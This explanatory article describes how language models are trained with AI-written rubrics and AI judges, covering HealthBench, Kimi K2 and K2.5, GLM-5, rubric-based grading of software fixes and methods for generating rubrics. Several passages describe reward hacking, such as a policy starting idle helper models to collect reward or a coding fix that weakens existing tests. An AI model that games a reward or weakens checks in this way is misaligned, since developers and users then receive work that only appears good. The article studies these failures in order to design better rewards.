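# Training language models with AI-written rubrics and AI judges

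## How language models are trained with rewards, and where rubrics come in

Rubric-based training is a method for improving a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A second model, the *judge*, marks the first model's answers against a written list of criteria, the *rubric*, and the marks steer what the first model learns to write. The term *rubric* comes from educational measurement, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). A familiar example is a teacher's marking sheet for an essay. In training, a model often writes the rubric too.

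Developers use the method mostly for tasks that have no answer key. A computer can check whether a sum is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether a reply to a worried patient is good or whether a research report covers what it should.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Rubrics supply that score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat, which acts by switching the heating on or off and does well when the room stays near the chosen temperature.

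With a language model, the model under training is the *policy* and the number is the *reward*. The policy writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and draws each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The same question therefore gets a somewhat different answer each time, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation. One round goes like this:

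1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers to it. In the experiments of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, it wrote 16.
2. Something outside the policy gives each answer a reward.
3. A training algorithm slightly adjusts the policy's internal numbers, so that answers with an above-average reward become more probable and answers with a below-average reward become less so.
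4. The process repeats with other prompts, many thousands of times.

Suppose the policy writes four answers that receive rewards of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.45, so training makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable, with the largest decrease for the last. Each prompt changes the policy only slightly, but over a whole run the policy shifts towards whatever the better-scoring answers had in common.

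The other common kind of training teaches a model to imitate worked examples, but in reinforcement learning the policy gets only a reward for each answer, with no model answer to copy and no explanation of what was wrong with the poor ones. Reinforcement learning can only make more common what the policy already writes occasionally, because an answer that never appears never earns a reward. It reinforces whatever earns a high reward, for whatever reason, so the result depends almost entirely on where the reward comes from.

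### Human preferences and the reward model

The first widely used source of rewards was human preference. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate model, the *reward model*, on many such choices to predict which answer a person would pick. The reward model can score any answer to any prompt with no person present. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that RLHF typically takes at least tens of thousands of human labels.

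A reward model suits qualities that people can recognise but would struggle to put into words, such as helpfulness, tone or tact. Developers can build one for any field in which they can gather comparisons. Its weakness is that each comparison records only which answer a person preferred, and not whether they liked its accuracy, its length or its bullet points. Gunjal and colleagues note that these models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and on the quirks of the people who labelled the answers. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an explainer on the method, adds that developers lose fine control because the standard exists only as an aggregate of thousands of choices. If they change their minds about what a good answer is, they have to collect comparisons again.

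The comparisons also depend on what the labeller knows. If a labeller cannot tell a correct drug dose from a dangerous one, their comparisons carry no information about doses, and the reward model cannot learn about them from anywhere else.

### Exact checks

The second source uses no learned judgement. A *verifiable reward* comes from a rule that a computer applies, such as whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the program passes its software tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0. Lambert credits the term to Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to this kind of training. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned model, so developers can train for longer before the training goes wrong.

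The rule works only in fields with clear-cut answers, such as mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues point out that even there, a reward for the outcome alone misses faulty reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through errors earns the same 1 as a sound one.

Other subjects can be forced into this form. Medicine, for example, has plenty of multiple-choice exam questions that a computer can mark exactly. But *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions don't test much of what a clinical conversation demands, including clear communication, awareness of context and attention to safety. A policy trained on exam questions may well learn some medicine, but the reward gives it no reason to ask a patient for a missing detail, because exam questions never require it to.

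### A judge with a list

The third source of reward is a capable language model that grades the answer. It can be used on as wide a range of tasks as human preference, and it has some of the definiteness of an exact check. In the simplest version, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a score from 1 to 10. This needs no training data, but the score is as opaque as a reward model's, and Wolfe lists several known biases of such judges, including a preference for long answers and for answers they wrote themselves.

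A rubric divides the judgment of a response into *criteria*, each describing one thing to look for and weighted by its importance. The judge marks each criterion met or not met, and the weighted verdicts are combined into one reward, either by arithmetic or by the judge giving an overall rating. Chen and colleagues call this the atomic form of rubric because the judge decides only whether each criterion is met, not how well. Gunjal and colleagues show that an exact check is the simplest case of this scheme, a rubric with one criterion of weight 1 that a program checks instead of the judge.

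A judge with a rubric can grade any quality that someone can write down as a condition and that a reader can check by looking at the answer. This covers much of medicine, law, research and writing. However, an error that the rubric's writer did not foresee loses no points unless some criterion happens to cover it. Some criteria are also easy to write, but the judge cannot reliably decide whether an answer meets them. For example, a judge without access to a cited study can only guess whether it supports the claim.

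Grading against written text is older than these rubrics. In December 2022, Bai and colleagues described one influential version, called Constitutional AI. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm. Instead of collecting those labels, they wrote a "constitution" of around ten principles in plain English.

The training had two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, the prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommended an app, then rewrote its answer to object that this invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose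 the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers used these choices instead of human choices about harm to train a preference model, which supplied the reward, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

Part of the appeal was that people could read the standard. Bai and colleagues argue that anyone can read ten sentences and object to them, but no one can summarise tens of thousands of private labels. They admit that they chose their ten sentences in a fairly ad hoc way, and they thought a wider group should rework such lists in future.

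Constitutional AI differs from the rubrics now in use in two ways. Its judge compared pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on those comparisons produced the reward, whereas a rubric judge can score each new answer directly. More importantly, Constitutional AI used the same principles for every prompt. A principle about harm applies to questions about both wifi and medicines, but it contains nothing specific to either subject. Prompt-specific rubrics give each prompt its own list of criteria.

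A judge needs to know less when the criteria are specific to the prompt. In one of their comparisons, Gunjal and colleagues use the same generic list for every prompt, which includes criteria such as whether the response is concise and whether it contains correct information. To apply the second criterion, a judge must already know which information is correct. A prompt-specific criterion can include the correct fact, so the judge only has to check whether it appears in the answer. However, somebody must write a new list for every prompt. Training sets contain tens of thousands of prompts, so developers often have a model write the lists.

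### What a rubric looks like: HealthBench

The best-known rubrics of this kind come from HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025 to measure how well models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. Each ends with a user message that the model must answer, and each has its own list of criteria written by physicians. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that there were 262 physicians, from 60 countries and 26 specialties. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so the physicians mainly contributed the standard for a good reply.

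Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points go to content that a good answer should have, and negative points to errors and dangerous omissions. An automated judge decides which criteria the answer meets. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as the answer's total points divided by the most it could have earned from the positive criteria.

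Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce one conversation in which the user is treating a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The patient has bled heavily into a joint. Staff have given factor replacement, the clotting protein that such patients lack, but the patient's blood pressure is still falling, the swelling is growing, and the user does not know what to do. The table shows four of the criteria, paraphrased, applied to an answer that recommends fluids and more clotting factor but gives no dose and never tells the user to call for help.

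| Criterion | Points | Met? | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user, within the first one or two sentences, to call for emergency help | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

If these four criteria were the whole rubric, the answer would get −3 out of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. An answer containing only the call for help would score 0.4, while one that gave the fluids and the exact dose but left out the call would score 0.2. The weights reflect a medical judgement that the writer cannot handle the situation alone, and that getting more people into the room matters more than any single treatment.

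A second HealthBench item, which appears in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), has a rubric that spells out more of the knowledge needed for grading. An emergency physician asks about current guidelines for cardiac arrest in hospital. One criterion gives 10 points for stating that the recommended depth of chest compressions remains 5 to 6 centimetres. Another deducts 6 points for claiming that the drug vasopressin should be used alone in place of epinephrine. A judge needs very little medical knowledge to apply either criterion.

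Criteria this specific are also tied to a time and a place. The one on compression depth refers to a 2023 update and is valid only until that guidance changes. Hisada and colleagues had to do far more than translate when they adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, because the originals assumed other countries' emergency numbers, insurance arrangements, blood-pressure categories and medicines. If they had changed only the product name in one criterion about cough syrup, it would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

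HealthBench only measures models. To train with a rubric of this form, developers use the score as the reward. The policy writes several answers, the judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

### The reward as a stand-in

The developers want good medical advice, but training raises the score that the judge and the rubric produce. That score is a *proxy reward*, meaning that it stands in for the quality the developers care about but may not match it. *Reward hacking* happens when the policy raises the proxy without producing that quality.

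Call centres offer an everyday example. A manager who wants customers' problems solved quickly pays a bonus for short calls. At first staff get to the point sooner, which helps everyone. Then some find that the surest way to shorten a difficult call is to transfer it or disconnect. The average call gets even shorter and bonuses rise, but the customers with the hardest problems call back the next day.

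The same thing can happen without the policy intending to cheat. The haemophilia rubric awards its points for fluids for a mention alone, so an answer that adds "consider fluid resuscitation" in its last line gets the same 7 points as one that explains how much to give and how fast. If the policy happens to write the shorter version, training on this reward won't move it toward the longer one.

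## Which tasks AI judges now grade, and what developers disclose

A policy can raise any proxy reward without getting better at the task, so developers have good reason to grade as much of an answer as they can with a program and use a judge only for the rest. How much a program can grade depends on the task.

| Task | What a program can check | What it misses | Reward that usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
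| Maths problem with a known answer | The final answer | Bad reasoning that happens to end correctly | Exact check |
| Fixing a bug in software | Whether the tests pass | Faults the tests don't cover, needless edits | Tests, plus a rubric |
| Following detailed instructions | Length, required format | Tone, and anything else that needs a reader | Both |
| Research report | Layout | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Mostly a rubric |
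| Proof in ordinary prose | Almost nothing | The argument itself | A judge |
| Short story, personal advice | Length | Nearly everything readers care about | A rubric or a reward model |

### When an exact check is enough

An exact check is better than an AI judge whenever it covers most of what the developers want. It always gives the same answer the same mark, and a confident tone doesn't affect it. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large collection of tasks with exact checks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained K2 on maths and science questions with known answers, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and programming problems with tests. It kept only questions of moderate difficulty, estimated from how often an earlier version of the model solved them. If every answer to a question passes, or every answer fails, they all get the same reward, so training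 can't favour one over another.

Exact checks take little computing power in maths but can take a lot in software, where each attempted fix needs its own working copy of the project to run in. Moonshot AI built a system that could run more than 10,000 of these copies at once.

Some rewards that look exact depend on a model's judgment. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, describes training on maths, science, code and problems that require tools. Every reward was 1 or 0, assigned by "judge models or evaluation systems" chosen for each source of questions. A model is useful here because a correct answer can take several forms, and a program that compares text might reject "one half" when the answer key has 0.5. Deciding whether two answers agree is far easier than grading an essay, but the judge can still get it wrong.

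A reward that can be measured exactly can also encourage the wrong behavior. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI trained a model to divide large tasks among helper models working in parallel. Part of the reward was for starting helpers, which a program can count without error, but a model can earn that reward by starting many helpers with nothing useful to do. The team therefore added a reward for helpers that finish their work. It phased out both rewards during training, so that by the end only the result of the task counted.

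### When a check covers part of the quality

Most professional work is harder to grade than arithmetic and easier to grade than fiction. A program can check whether an answer follows an instruction to write 200 words without bullet points, but an instruction to sound sympathetic without sounding scripted needs a reader. For K2, Moonshot AI used code to check the first kind of instruction and an AI judge for the second. It also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the material the model was given.

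Developers who use several partial measures have to decide how to combine them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains a model to write research reports and rewards it with a weighted sum of four scores. The rubric counts for 50%, format and citation quality for 20% each, and use of the search tool for 10%. A report that scores 0.6 on the rubric, 0.5 on citations and 1 on the other two would receive 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

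Adding rewards lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another. Under these weights, a report with perfect format, citations and searching would earn 0.5 even if it met none of the rubric's criteria. The alternative is to make the exact check a condition, so that a software fix that fails its tests gets no reward however many criteria it meets. That makes sense when failing the check means the answer is useless, as with a program that doesn't run. It is a poor choice when the check is unreliable, because a good answer that wrongly fails gets no reward.

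Z.ai similarly treated correctness as a prerequisite for tone and style when training GLM-5, on the grounds that a polished answer containing a false claim can mislead the user.

A program can check a numerical answer to a maths question, or every step of a proof in a formal language, but it can't reliably check a proof written in ordinary prose. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model trained on 9,597 problems to write the kind of full proofs required by the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The team largely followed the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier model whose proofs a second model graded. The training reward and the score on a separate set of problems both rose quickly, but GPT-5.5 marked the separate set, so both figures seem to depend on a model's judgement of the proofs.

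### When there is no exact check

For open-ended conversation and writing, the realistic choice is between a reward model trained on human preferences and a judge that reads the answer. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with both, along with fixed rules, and *GLM-5* gives an unusually direct comparison of the three. Rules are precise but only cover what someone can express as a rule. Reward models that output a bare score are fast and consistent, but the model being trained can more easily find superficial patterns that raise the score. *Generative reward models*, which are language models that write an evaluation of the answer, are harder to fool in this way but may score the same answer differently each time. Z.ai combined all three to offset the weaknesses of each. The comparison fits what is known about each method, but the passage gives no measurements to support it.

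A rubric reward needs criteria that people can write down and a judge can check, and developers need an independent way to find out when the judge is wrong. Without that, nobody can tell whether a rising reward means better answers. The haemophilia question from HealthBench suits a rubric reward because doctors agree on most of what the reply must contain and other doctors can check the judge's marks. A short story is a poor candidate because it can have everything on a list of things good stories often have and still be dull, so human comparisons may work better there.

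Developers can also use rubrics cautiously, to select examples for the model to imitate. Before K2's reinforcement learning began, Moonshot AI built a large set of practice tasks, each with a rubric, around more than 3,000 real software tools and more than 20,000 invented ones. Models attempted the tasks, a judge compared each attempt with the rubric, and only the successful attempts went into the training data. The judge's mistakes still let some bad examples through, but the policy doesn't get thousands of chances to learn which mistakes earn a reward.

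### How Kimi K2 grades its own answers

Moonshot AI released K2 in July 2025, when many developers distrusted AI grading. According to the commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the technical paper for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from earlier that year, gave reward hacking as the reason for not using language models as graders at any stage. Moonshot AI used K2 itself to grade everything that lacked an exact check, including creative writing and open-ended questions.

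The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns the basics of judging from a mixture of public and in-house datasets of preferences.
2. K2 receives an open-ended prompt and writes several answers. In this role the team calls it the *actor*.
3. K2 then acts as the *critic*. It compares the answers two at a time, with a set of rubrics to guide it, and ranks them.
4. The comparisons supply the reward, and training makes the preferred answers more likely.
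5. In the same run, K2 also answers prompts that have exact checks. The team uses these answers, whose quality it knows, to keep updating the critic.

The third step uses three kinds of rubrics. Core rubrics set out the general values the company wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and the company's data team writes others for particular kinds of request. The developers can make some rubrics mandatory. For the rest, the critic can weigh the rubric against its own judgment of what makes a good answer, so the written rubrics are only part of the standard used to grade K2.

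Comparing answers differs from the HealthBench scheme, in which each answer gets its own score. Picking the better of two poems is usually easier than deciding whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. But a ranking only shows which answer is better, so the best of four bad answers still comes first. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments, since four answers make six pairs and 16 make 120.

The fifth step, the most original part of the design, corrects the critic during training. The policy's answers change as it trains, and a critic that learned to judge earlier answers may misjudge the new ones. Suppose K2 writes one right and one wrong solution to an equation, and the critic prefers the wrong one. The exact check exposes the error, so training can correct the critic. Moonshot AI argues that correcting the critic on maths and code will also make it better at judging essays and advice, where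 no exact check exists.

The approach depends on how far that transfer goes. It seems plausible for skills that both kinds of task need, such as noticing a contradiction or a missed instruction. It is harder to see how checking equations would make a critic better at judging humour or tact. Maths practice also cannot remove the problem that the actor and the critic are the same model, with the same knowledge. If K2 wrongly believes that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, it may write that in an answer and then approve it.

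In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes. It is consistent with Moonshot AI's argument but doesn't test it, because the votes reflect everything that went into K2, not just the self-judging.

### Judges for agents: Kimi K2.5

Seven months later, with K2.5, Moonshot AI extended AI grading from conversation to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. K2.5 still receives a rule-based reward for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. Generative reward models add a finer judgement for chat, coding agents, search agents, and agents that produce finished objects such as documents or web pages.

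Developers add a judge where an exact check already exists because the check can't distinguish between answers that pass it. For example, two coding agents might both fix a bug and pass every test, but one explains the change in three clear sentences while the other buries the important part in a page of notes. Both get a reward of 1 from the tests, so the tests alone don't reward the clearer explanation. The judges for Moonshot AI's K2.5 grade qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, the right amount of detail and the look of what the agent made. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different contexts, partly to make gaming harder. Its account of the rewards doesn't give the weight of the judge's score relative to the exact check, so outsiders can't tell how much reward a well-presented answer could get if it failed the check.

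K2.5's training on images uses exact checks for some tasks, even where an answer can be partly right, and an AI judge for others. When the model draws a box around an object, the reward depends on how closely its box overlaps the correct one, and when it counts objects, on how far off the count is. For a set of artificial visual puzzles, the team used the older K2 to check the answers.

Other evidence suggests that rubric rewards can help agents. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), for example, an open model gained 11.4 percentage points on workplace tasks it had not trained on.

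### How standard is the practice?

The clearest statements come from developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Moonshot AI states that it used AI judges with written rubrics for both K2 and K2.5. Z.ai states that it used language models to evaluate open-ended answers for GLM-5, but its account of that stage does not mention rubrics and at most implies their use.

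The evidence for DeepSeek-V4 is second-hand. Kili Technology, which sells AI training data, reports that a generative reward model replaced older scoring models on tasks that are hard to verify. It adds that the method still needs evaluation data that people produce using rubrics, a claim in which the company has a commercial interest.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks but does not explain where the rewards come from, and the launch post by Kimi (2026) leaves the details of training to the technical report. Moonshot probably still uses AI judges in training, since it had just extended that method, but this is an inference from K2 and K2.5. The launch post does name an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only as the marker of one of the tests of the finished model, not as a source of training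 rewards.

For closed models, whose weights are private, the developers' published methods are a better guide than analogy with open models. Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper described training on an AI model's choices between answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite two 2024 methods from OpenAI. Rule Based Rewards turned written rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour, and Deliberative Alignment applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt. So two leading closed developers have trained models against written standards, at least for safety. These papers do not establish that current versions of Claude or GPT learn medicine or report-writing from prompt-specific rubrics, and they are even weaker evidence that Google's Gemini does.

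AI grading of open-ended tasks can therefore fairly be called standard practice at Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which use it alongside exact checks, and probably at DeepSeek. The term is too strong for giving each prompt its own weighted checklist, because K2 ranks pairs of answers using mostly general rubrics, and GLM-5's developers publish no criteria in their account of the method. For closed models, the evidence supports only the claim that their developers have used AI grading.

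### Checking a rubric against real tests

Software is one of the few areas where researchers can measure how good a rubric is, because many programming tasks have both a set of tests and qualities that the tests miss. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, did this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with hidden tests that a correct fix must pass.

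For each problem, an AI agent explored the project's code and wrote a rubric. It could read files and run commands, but it could not see the hidden tests or the real fix. The criteria fell into four groups:

- whether the edits were small and in the right place;
- whether the fix did what the bug report asked;
- whether it avoided cheating, for example by weakening existing tests;
- whether the code would run properly.

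Each criterion had a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The judge, GPT-5, read the proposed fix without running it and marked each criterion met or not met. The score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so it ranged from 0 to 1.

The researchers then compared these scores with the results of the hidden tests using ROC-AUC, which measures how often a randomly chosen fix that passes the tests scores higher than a randomly chosen fix that fails. Uninformative scores would give 0.5, and perfect ones would give 1. The rubrics reached 0.886, so they scored the passing fix higher about 89% of the time. Passing fixes mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing fixes often scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

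A second measure, PR-AUC, shows how well the highest scores pick out passing fixes when most fixes fail. About 23% of the fixes in this comparison passed, so uninformative scores would get a PR-AUC of roughly 0.23. The rubrics got 0.722, which is a strong result, but a high score is still far from a guarantee that a fix will pass.

Both measures appear to pool fixes for different problems, so some of the agreement may reflect easy problems getting both higher scores and more passes. Training requires telling apart several answers to the same prompt, which is harder. The main experiment comes closer to that, since two small coding models each wrote 16 fixes for every problem and the rubric was used to choose one of the 16.

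| How the fix was chosen | Problems solved, Qwen3-32B | Problems solved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an AI agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By the rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the real tests (the best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

When at least one of the 16 fixes was correct, a judge with a rubric chose a correct one about four times in five. The gain over a judge with no rubric was fairly small, at 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points. The rubrics also worked better than tests that an agent wrote for the purpose, which have to run before they can be used to separate good fixes from bad ones. This second comparison is more useful for deciding what to do when a project has no good tests of its own.

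Some fixes that passed the real tests failed the rubrics. The researchers asked GPT-5 to sort the objections to such fixes for a sample of 100 problems, and it classed 54% of the objections as useful. The most common useful objections were that the fix treated a symptom but not the cause, or that it did not handle unusual inputs. The other 46% were mostly noise, such as criteria that accepted only one particular solution. Even the original human-written fixes sometimes lost points for changing a different part of the code from the one the rubric called for. The 54% is best treated as a rough estimate because GPT-5 was also the judge in the main experiment.

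This evidence supports rewarding code with both tests and a rubric where good tests exist. The tests should decide whether a fix works, and the rubric can cover what they miss, as long as its weight is low enough that a wrong objection doesn't outweigh a pass. It is weaker evidence for training on the rubric alone, because the researchers used rubrics to choose between finished fixes, and the models that wrote those fixes had never been rewarded for pleasing this judge. Failed fixes generally did well on the criteria about cheating, which suggests the models were honestly trying and falling short. A model trained for weeks against the same rubric might fail differently.

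Most of the cost is in writing the rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics*, a shorter account of the work, report that writing rubrics needs a leading model but a much lighter one can grade nearly as well. A developer pays for the rubric once and can reuse it for every attempt at the problem. Giving the rubric-writing agent access to the code also helped. When the same model wrote rubrics from the bug report alone, the share of problems solved fell by 4.0 percentage points for one coding model and 1.4 for the other. A bug report describes what goes wrong but rarely mentions which existing function a good fix should use or what else in the project depends on it.

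## Writing the rubric with a model

A rubric that a model writes in one call may be worse than no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which correctness decides which answer of a pair is better. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric. Its accuracy fell to 42.9%, below chance, when it wrote a rubric from the prompt and graded both answers against it.

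Rubrics written this way tend to be generic, and generic criteria don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that on health questions, judges passed both good and bad answers on broad criteria, which left many pairs tied. Ties may also explain part of GPT-4o's drop, which Shen and colleagues attribute in part to criteria that favour the worse answer.

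### What the writer model sees

The simplest improvement is to give the model that writes the rubric more than the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues gave o3-mini and GPT-4o a reference answer for each question and had them turn it into 7 to 20 criteria, so the rubric already contained the facts a judge needed. This method requires a correct reference answer, and it can produce criteria that accept only the reference's way of solving the problem.

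Sample answers are easier to get, because any model can write them. When Shen and colleagues showed GPT-4o sample answers before it wrote the rubric, its accuracy as a judge on JudgeBench rose to 66.8%. They ran the same comparison on a large set of human preferences and repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 405B as rubric writer and judge. In these three additional tests, sample answers recovered most of the accuracy lost by using a rubric written without them, but the judge was still 1 to 2.5 points less accurate than with no rubric.

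If developers know which of two answers people preferred, they can also have a model draft a rubric from that pair. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a dataset of rubrics made this way. The developers kept only the rubrics that agreed with the recorded preference.

For a new health question, Dhole and Agichtein's system finds the 20 most similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics and puts those rubrics in the prompt as examples. The new rubric then tends to copy the experts' level of detail, but this works only in fields where someone has already paid experts to write many rubrics.

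The writer model's ability also matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had five models write rubrics from JudgeBench prompts alone and gave all the rubrics to the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge was right 61.5% of the time with GPT-4.1's rubrics and 85.4% of the time with GLM-5.1's, a much newer model. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so a strong writer can probably solve the problem and put the solution in the criteria. That would help much less with a request for advice.

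### From a draft to a finished list

Most methods call for criteria that test one thing, have a clear pass condition and contain any facts the judge needs. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Handshake AI that applies these standards strictly. Its judge sees the answer and one criterion but never the original prompt, so it can't apply a criterion that depends on anything else.

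A criterion such as "explains the dose and warns about side effects" needs splitting, because an answer may do only half of it. Shen and colleagues also split criteria that are merely too easy. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, works like this:

1. The writer model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts about seven criteria.
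2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones.
3. The system drops any new criterion that repeats an existing one, or that favours the answers of a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those of GPT-4o.
4. The cycle continues until the system has rejected 15 proposals. By then the list usually has about 20 criteria.

GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with these rubrics, 17.7 points above its score with no rubric. Much of that gain depended on including sample answers from Gemini. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the same method reached only 62.3%, so the judge may have benefited as much from a stronger model's solutions as from better-organised criteria.

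The next step is to set the weights. Gunjal and colleagues have the writer model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Tkachenko and colleagues use Critical, Major and Minor, worth 5, 3 and 1 points. Labels like these don't account for overlap between criteria. If three criteria all depend on whether the answer mentions side effects, the model is rewarded three times for one sentence.

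Shen and colleagues reduce this double counting by setting the weights with a formula. They show that the chance of preferring the wrong answer is at most exp(−S²/2V), where S measures how strongly the weighted criteria point to the better answer and V is the variance of the errors in their weighted total. V is larger when criteria go wrong together. Measuring S requires answers that people have already labelled, so the researchers estimate only Σ, the matrix of covariances between criteria, and set the weights to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones.

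Suppose there are three criteria with equal variance. The first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The formula gives the first two a weight of about 0.75 each and the third a weight of 1, which raises the third's share of the reward from 33% to 40%. Two criteria that always agreed would still have a combined weight of 1.41 instead of 1, so deleting duplicates works better than relying on the weights. On JudgeBench the formula scored 73.3%, against 72.4% for weights that a model chose and 70.0% for equal weights, but the choice of criteria mattered far more than the choice of weights.

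Finally, developers should check that the rubric separates answers of different quality. Tkachenko and colleagues test each criterion on five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers meet a criterion, the difference in pass rates is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Their system deletes criteria with a difference below −0.10.

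The check assumes that whatever the stronger model does more often is better. This is usually reasonable, but strong models have faults too. If GPT-5.1 pads its answers more than the weak model does, a criterion against padding will get a negative difference and the system will delete it.

### RubricHub

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, mostly from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, carried out the whole procedure for about 110,000 prompts. Medicine and science each supplied 27% of the prompts, and the rest covered instruction following, writing and chat. Their method has three stages:

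1. **Drafting.** A model reads the prompt, one sample response and a set of principles for good criteria, and writes a rubric.
2. **Merging.** Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, draft rubrics separately. A model then combines the drafts, removes repetition and resolves conflicts.
3. **Hardening.** A model studies two of the best-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. A check that code is correct might become a check that it handles unusual inputs efficiently.

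The third stage is there because a rubric that every good answer passes gives training no way to rank those answers. On the finished rubrics, even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1. The disadvantage is that the medical and writing rubrics are long, averaging more than 30 criteria, although the team's own principles recommend 3 to 25. With eight answers to each prompt, the judge must give more than 240 verdicts every time a medical prompt comes up in training.

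The team then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, in two steps. In the first, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt in a sample, and Qwen learned to imitate the best answer if it scored above 0.6, which gave 30,000 examples. The second step was reinforcement learning on the rubrics, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The team used only positive criteria. Adding negative ones lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which the researchers attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on them.

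| Version of Qwen3-14B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 |
| Official chat version, without extended reasoning | 46.7 |
| Base model after imitation only | 44.4 |
| Base model after reinforcement learning only, simple rubrics | 60.9 |
| Base model after reinforcement learning only, full rubrics | 66.2 |
| Base model after both steps, full rubrics | 69.3 |

The rise from 22.8 to 69.3 is large partly because the base model had not been trained to act as an assistant. The gain over the official chat version, which is a fairer comparison, is 22.6 points. The three-stage method accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single pass took the model to 60.9, and the extra stages added 5.3 points.

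Another comparison seems to favour the method much more strongly. On the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used, replacing their rubrics with new ones raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. But the new rubrics also came from much newer models, so the gain combines the effects of the method and the newer models.

The score of 69.3 is useful because it shows that a policy trained on model-written rubrics went on to meet many more of the criteria that physicians had written for other questions. It also beat the 67.2 that the team lists for GPT-5, but this doesn't mean that Qwen3-14B gives better medical advice. Training and test both used an AI judge to award points for listed content, so a policy that has learned to cover many checkable points has an advantage on this kind of test, whether or not patients or doctors would prefer its answers.

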